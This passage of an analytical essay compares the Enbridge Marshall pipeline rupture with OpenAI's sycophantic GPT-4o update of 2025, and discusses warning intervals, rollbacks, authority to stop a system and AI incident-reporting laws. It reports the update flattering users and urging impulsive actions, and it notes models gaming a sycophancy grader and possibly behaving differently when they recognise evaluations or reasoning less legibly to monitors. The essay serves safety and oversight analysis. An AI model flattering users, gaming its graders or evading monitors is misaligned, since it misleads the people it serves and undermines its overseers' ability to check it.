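Monitors that read a model's chain of thought also depend on that reasoning being legible and complete. Williams and colleagues, whose own graders rely on it to identify deception, warn that future models may reason less legibly or leave out important steps. Records of what an agent did, such as the files it changed or the payments it made, do not depend on the model's account of itself.

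An overseer needs data from deployment even to judge whether a test is realistic, as *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues. Hsu and Arnesen are beginning to track the gap between evaluation and real use directly, much as the road tests compared a car's emissions with its legal limit. A small gap proves little, because OpenAI's simulation was off by a median factor of 1.5 even with no sign that models behaved differently when replayed. A larger gap is worth investigating. The cause may be a fault in the test, a change in what users ask for, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation.

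## Acting on a warning in time

A warning prevents a failure only if someone finishes acting on it before the failure happens. Acting takes four steps. Detection lasts from the first measurable sign until someone receives the alarm or test result. Diagnosis means working out what the sign means, decision means choosing a response and getting permission for it, and repair means carrying it out. All four have to fit inside the warning interval w:

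detection + diagnosis + decision + repair ≤ w

The invented bearing gives 60 days of warning and is read every 30 days, so detection takes 30 days in the worst case. If an analyst then needs 7 days to study the reading, a manager needs 10 to approve a shutdown, and getting and fitting a new bearing takes 20, the total is 67 days and the pump fails before it is repaired. A better sensor would prevent this, and so would ordering the bearing while the manager is deciding, which cuts the total to 57 days.

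More sensing shortens only the first of the four steps. At East Palestine, the analyst never noticed the detector's alert, so diagnosis never began. When a fault gives no warning, as with a bad software update, the harm lasts as long as all four steps take together.

### The crack that an inspection had recorded

On July 25, 2010, an oil pipeline burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. The Canadian company Enbridge owned the pipeline and ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), estimates the spill at about 843,000 gallons. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

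Enbridge inspected the line by sending measuring tools through it with the oil. In 2005 an ultrasonic tool recorded 7,257 possible cracks and notches, six of them in the section of pipe that later burst. One of the six, 51.6 inches long, grew into the rupture. The inspection had detected the defect nearly five years before the pipe burst, which was plenty of time to dig up the pipe and repair it.

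The first error in the diagnosis was a wrong label. A junior analyst at the inspection contractor, PII, classed all six defects as crack fields, or clusters of small cracks. A supervisor changed the label to "crack-like", which meant a single crack. Enbridge's rules required it to dig up the pipe if the longest crack in a crack field reached 2.5 inches. For a single crack, they required digging only if the crack went through more than 40% of the pipe wall, or if calculations predicted that the pipe would fail below its test pressure. When PII re-examined the data after the accident, it found a crack field whose longest crack was 3.5 inches. Enbridge would probably have dug up the pipe if the supervisor had kept the junior analyst's label.

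The calculation was also too optimistic. Enbridge used the crack tool's wall thickness of 0.285 inches, although the pipe's nominal thickness was 0.25 inches. It made no allowance for the tool's sizing error of 0.02 inches, nearly a third of the 0.063 inches that PII's method at the time gave for the crack. It also did not add the depth of the corrosion in which the crack had formed. The NTSB repeated the calculation and found that correcting any one of these errors would have put the defect on the list for digging. More frequent inspections would have helped little if Enbridge had judged each one by the same rules.

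### Seventeen hours of alarms

The pipe burst during a planned shutdown. Pressure alarms appeared in the control centre at once, and within minutes the leak-detection software, which compares expected and measured oil flow, also raised an alarm.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:58 pm | The pipe bursts and pressure alarms appear |
| 6:03 pm | By now the leak software has raised its most severe alarm, which an analyst soon attributes to a vapour bubble |
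| 9:25 pm | A resident reports a strong smell to the emergency services, and firefighters search for a natural gas leak but find none |
| 4:04–5:03 am | Staff restart the line and keep pumping despite repeated leak alarms |
| 7:20–7:52 am | Staff restart the line again, with the same result |
| 10:16 am | A regional manager sees no need to send anyone to walk the line, and agrees to a third start |
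| 11:17 am | A gas company worker phones to report oil in a creek |
| 11:18 am | Staff close valves on both sides of the rupture |

Detection took at most five minutes, diagnosis more than 17 hours, and the decision and valve closure about one minute. A perfect sensor would have saved at most five minutes.

The two restarts lasted 91 minutes in total and accounted for 81% of the spilled oil. Enbridge should have limited this by following its own rule, which required operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. The company introduced the rule after staff misread the signs in the same way in 1991 and pumped oil into another ruptured line for over an hour. At the average pumping rate during the restarts, ten minutes would have added about 75,000 gallons instead of 683,000. Shutting the line down then and keeping it shut would have made the whole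 spill nearly three-quarters smaller.

The staff's explanation was column separation, in which vapour forms in a section of pipe that is not completely full of oil. It produces readings much like those of a leak, and it was a common cause of leak alarms across the control centre. But staff had attributed only three alarms on this line to it in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat. During the first restart, staff pumped in oil at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after almost an hour the far end had received only 71,000 gallons. An operator remarked that either the line had drained or it was leaking.

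Staff kept believing the wrong explanation for several reasons. The leak software was known to be unreliable when vapour was present, and the analyst on duty told a shift lead that the alarm was "false". But an unreliable alarm is not evidence that a pipe is sound, and pressure readings near zero still pointed to a leak. The staff who restarted the line had taken over from an earlier shift, and both the operator and a shift lead said nobody had told them about the first alarms. To get past the ten-minute limit, they used a draft procedure that Enbridge had not approved. Canada's National Energy Board also states that the company repeatedly misinterpreted alarms and did not follow approved procedures.

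Inspection also interfered with monitoring. A new crack-inspection tool had entered the line the day before the rupture, and staff had closed valves at a pumping station for it. The leak software then had no live pressure readings from that station until the analyst corrected the problem by hand, which gave staff another reason to doubt its alarms.

The regional manager found it reassuring that "we haven't had any phone calls." Residents had been calling the emergency services all night, but nobody had passed the calls on to Enbridge, and nobody at the control centre had phoned Marshall to ask. A lack of complaints is reassuring only if complaints would reach the person waiting for them.

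### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts, generally looked good. So did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with other users'. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good evaluation and A/B results than to the testers' impressions.

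Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation syndicated in Khaleej Times, quotes employees as saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and opened an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the first detectable sign came before the release, when OpenAI could still have acted with almost no disruption to users. OpenAI misjudged the warning, as happened with the 2005 pipeline inspection.

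The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. Detection and diagnosis together took about two days, the decision less than one, and the repair one more. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

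OpenAI could begin the rollback before establishing the cause, because staff need to know only that the new version is worse than the old one. On May 2 the company still had only an early assessment that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. Rollback works best when updates are released one at a time, which did not happen in the Claude Code case.

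### Why approval ratings missed the fault

A useful sensor gives a worse reading as the fault grows, but approval ratings improve as an AI model becomes more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI model that either endorsed their actions or did not. Those who used the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

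Suppose users give ordinary answers an average rating of 5 out of 7 and sycophantic ones 9% more, or 5.45. If an update increases the share of sycophantic answers from 10% to 60%, the average rating rises from about 5.05 to 5.27. A chart set to detect a fall in approval would not trigger an alarm, and staff would probably mistake the rise for an improvement.

The ratings were also linked to the fault, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. An A/B test that used the same kind of rating therefore partly measured how well the training had worked.

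OpenAI initially said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if people come to regret flattering advice. But return visits are a poor substitute for ratings, since the participants in the experiment also intended to come back. The experiment measured what people said immediately afterwards, so it cannot show how they would feel or what they would do months later.

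A better sensor compares a model's answers with a judgement that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The forum's verdicts reflect mainly American norms and may sometimes be mistaken, but they don't change when a new model is more flattering. Across general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions roughly 50% more often than people did. In the version that *Science* published in 2026, the overall figure is 49%.

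Users' comments can still reveal problems that their ratings don't show, and OpenAI was watching user feedback, among other signals, that weekend. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even small updates.

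Later models were less sycophantic by OpenAI's own measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline test of sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The live figures are stronger evidence than the offline scores, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to score well on a particular grader. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October 2025 update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, cut responses that fell short in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

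These results show progress on a fault OpenAI already knew about, but not whether the new release process would stop the next unfamiliar one. That depends on whether managers will delay a popular update because a few testers dislike it.

### How quickly each remedy works

Stopping the harm is often much faster than fixing the fault. Enbridge closed the valves in a minute, but the pipeline did not return to service until September. Remedies for an AI model vary just as widely in how long they take.

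| Remedy | Time taken | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | The same night, for GPT-4o | Weaker effect than retraining |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About 24 hours, for GPT-4o | Brings back the earlier version's faults |
| Release a retrained model | Over three months, from the GPT-4o rollback to GPT-5 | Can introduce new faults |
| Recall weights that people have downloaded | Not possible | Copies stay in use |

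Suppose a faulty update causes 100 harmful answers an hour. Detection and diagnosis take 48 hours, the decision takes 6 and the rollback takes 24, so the fault produces 7,800 harmful answers. If a prompt change halved the rate as soon as the decision was made, the total would fall to 6,600. Releasing the update to only 1% of users first would reduce the total to 780, even if the smaller group made the whole response ten times slower.

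A rollback does not remove a fault that the earlier version also has. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, OpenAI went back to a March version that also had problems with sycophancy. An operator therefore needs to keep a version that it has tested for the fault, along with the software and computing capacity to run it.

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who rely on it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give users several months' notice before removing a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That is reasonable for a model people have used for a year, but the argument is much weaker for a three-day-old update, because withdrawing it brings back the version people were used to.

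Rolling back a model cannot undo a payment an agent has already sent or take back dangerous instructions a user has already read. When harm takes seconds, nobody has time to diagnose the problem and decide what to do, so the operator has to decide beforehand which actions a program should block. If a model's weights are downloadable, its developer can ask the companies that host it to switch to a corrected version, but each company decides whether to do so.

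### Who may stop the system

At Enbridge, the operators who ran the pipeline had the authority to stop the flow without fear of punishment, but they deferred to the analyst, who was supposed only to assess the alarm but also suggested a cause and proposed another restart. The supervisor who approved the second restart by phone also deferred to the analyst. The NTSB found that the supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question that advice.

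Formal permission to stop is therefore not enough. One person should be able to order a stop, but a restart should require evidence that the dangerous explanation is wrong, and someone who did not propose the harmless explanation should check that evidence. Enbridge's procedures did not ensure that staff ruled out a leak first, even though a leak was by far the more serious possibility.

An AI company can settle much of this before a release. It might agree that if graders find twice the usual rate of sycophancy in a sample of 1,000 responses, the engineer on duty will start a rollback within an hour. Only a named manager outside the product team could prevent the rollback, and that manager would have to record a reason. The plan would also name a deputy, the version to restore and the tests the update must pass before it is released again. Making the rollback the default matters because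 Enbridge's ten-minute rule relied on staff to apply it even when they had their own explanation for the warning. The trigger still needs a sensible threshold, or staff will learn to override it.

Staff also have to practise. Enbridge's operators trained on simulated leaks every year, but one told investigators that the simulators did not include the leak software's alarms. An AI company could deliberately introduce a fault into a test copy of its service and time each step until the old version is running again. Published policies contain little about such preparations. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the policies of 11 AI developers and found a dedicated framework for incident response and investigation in about half, although companies may do more than they publish.

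### Reporting an incident

Laws on AI incidents mostly set deadlines for reporting them to the authorities. Under California's SB 53, "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York deadline.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Status in December 2026 |
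|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents | Duties for high-risk systems postponed |

The EU deadlines apply to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical care. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the deadlines may have little practical effect before then.

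Reporting and correction are separate duties. A company could file a report on day 15 and leave the faulty system running, or fix a fault within an hour and never have to report it. OpenAI completed its rollback well within 15 days, and the GPT-4o update would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California. Reports are useful mainly because they let regulators look for patterns and warn other companies that use the same model.

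A deadline also depends on the date it is counted from. US pipeline rules gave operators 180 days after an inspection to gather enough information to judge whether a defect was a threat. Enbridge inspected the Marshall line for corrosion in October 2007 but dated its "discovery" of the defects to July 2009, 463 days after that period had ended, because the contractor kept revising the results. If the deadline for reporting an AI incident runs only from when a company concludes that one has occurred, a slow diagnosis will delay the report as well as the repair. The NTSB's remedy for pipelines was to require operators who have reached no conclusion after 180 days to tell the regulator and give a date by which they expect to have enough information.
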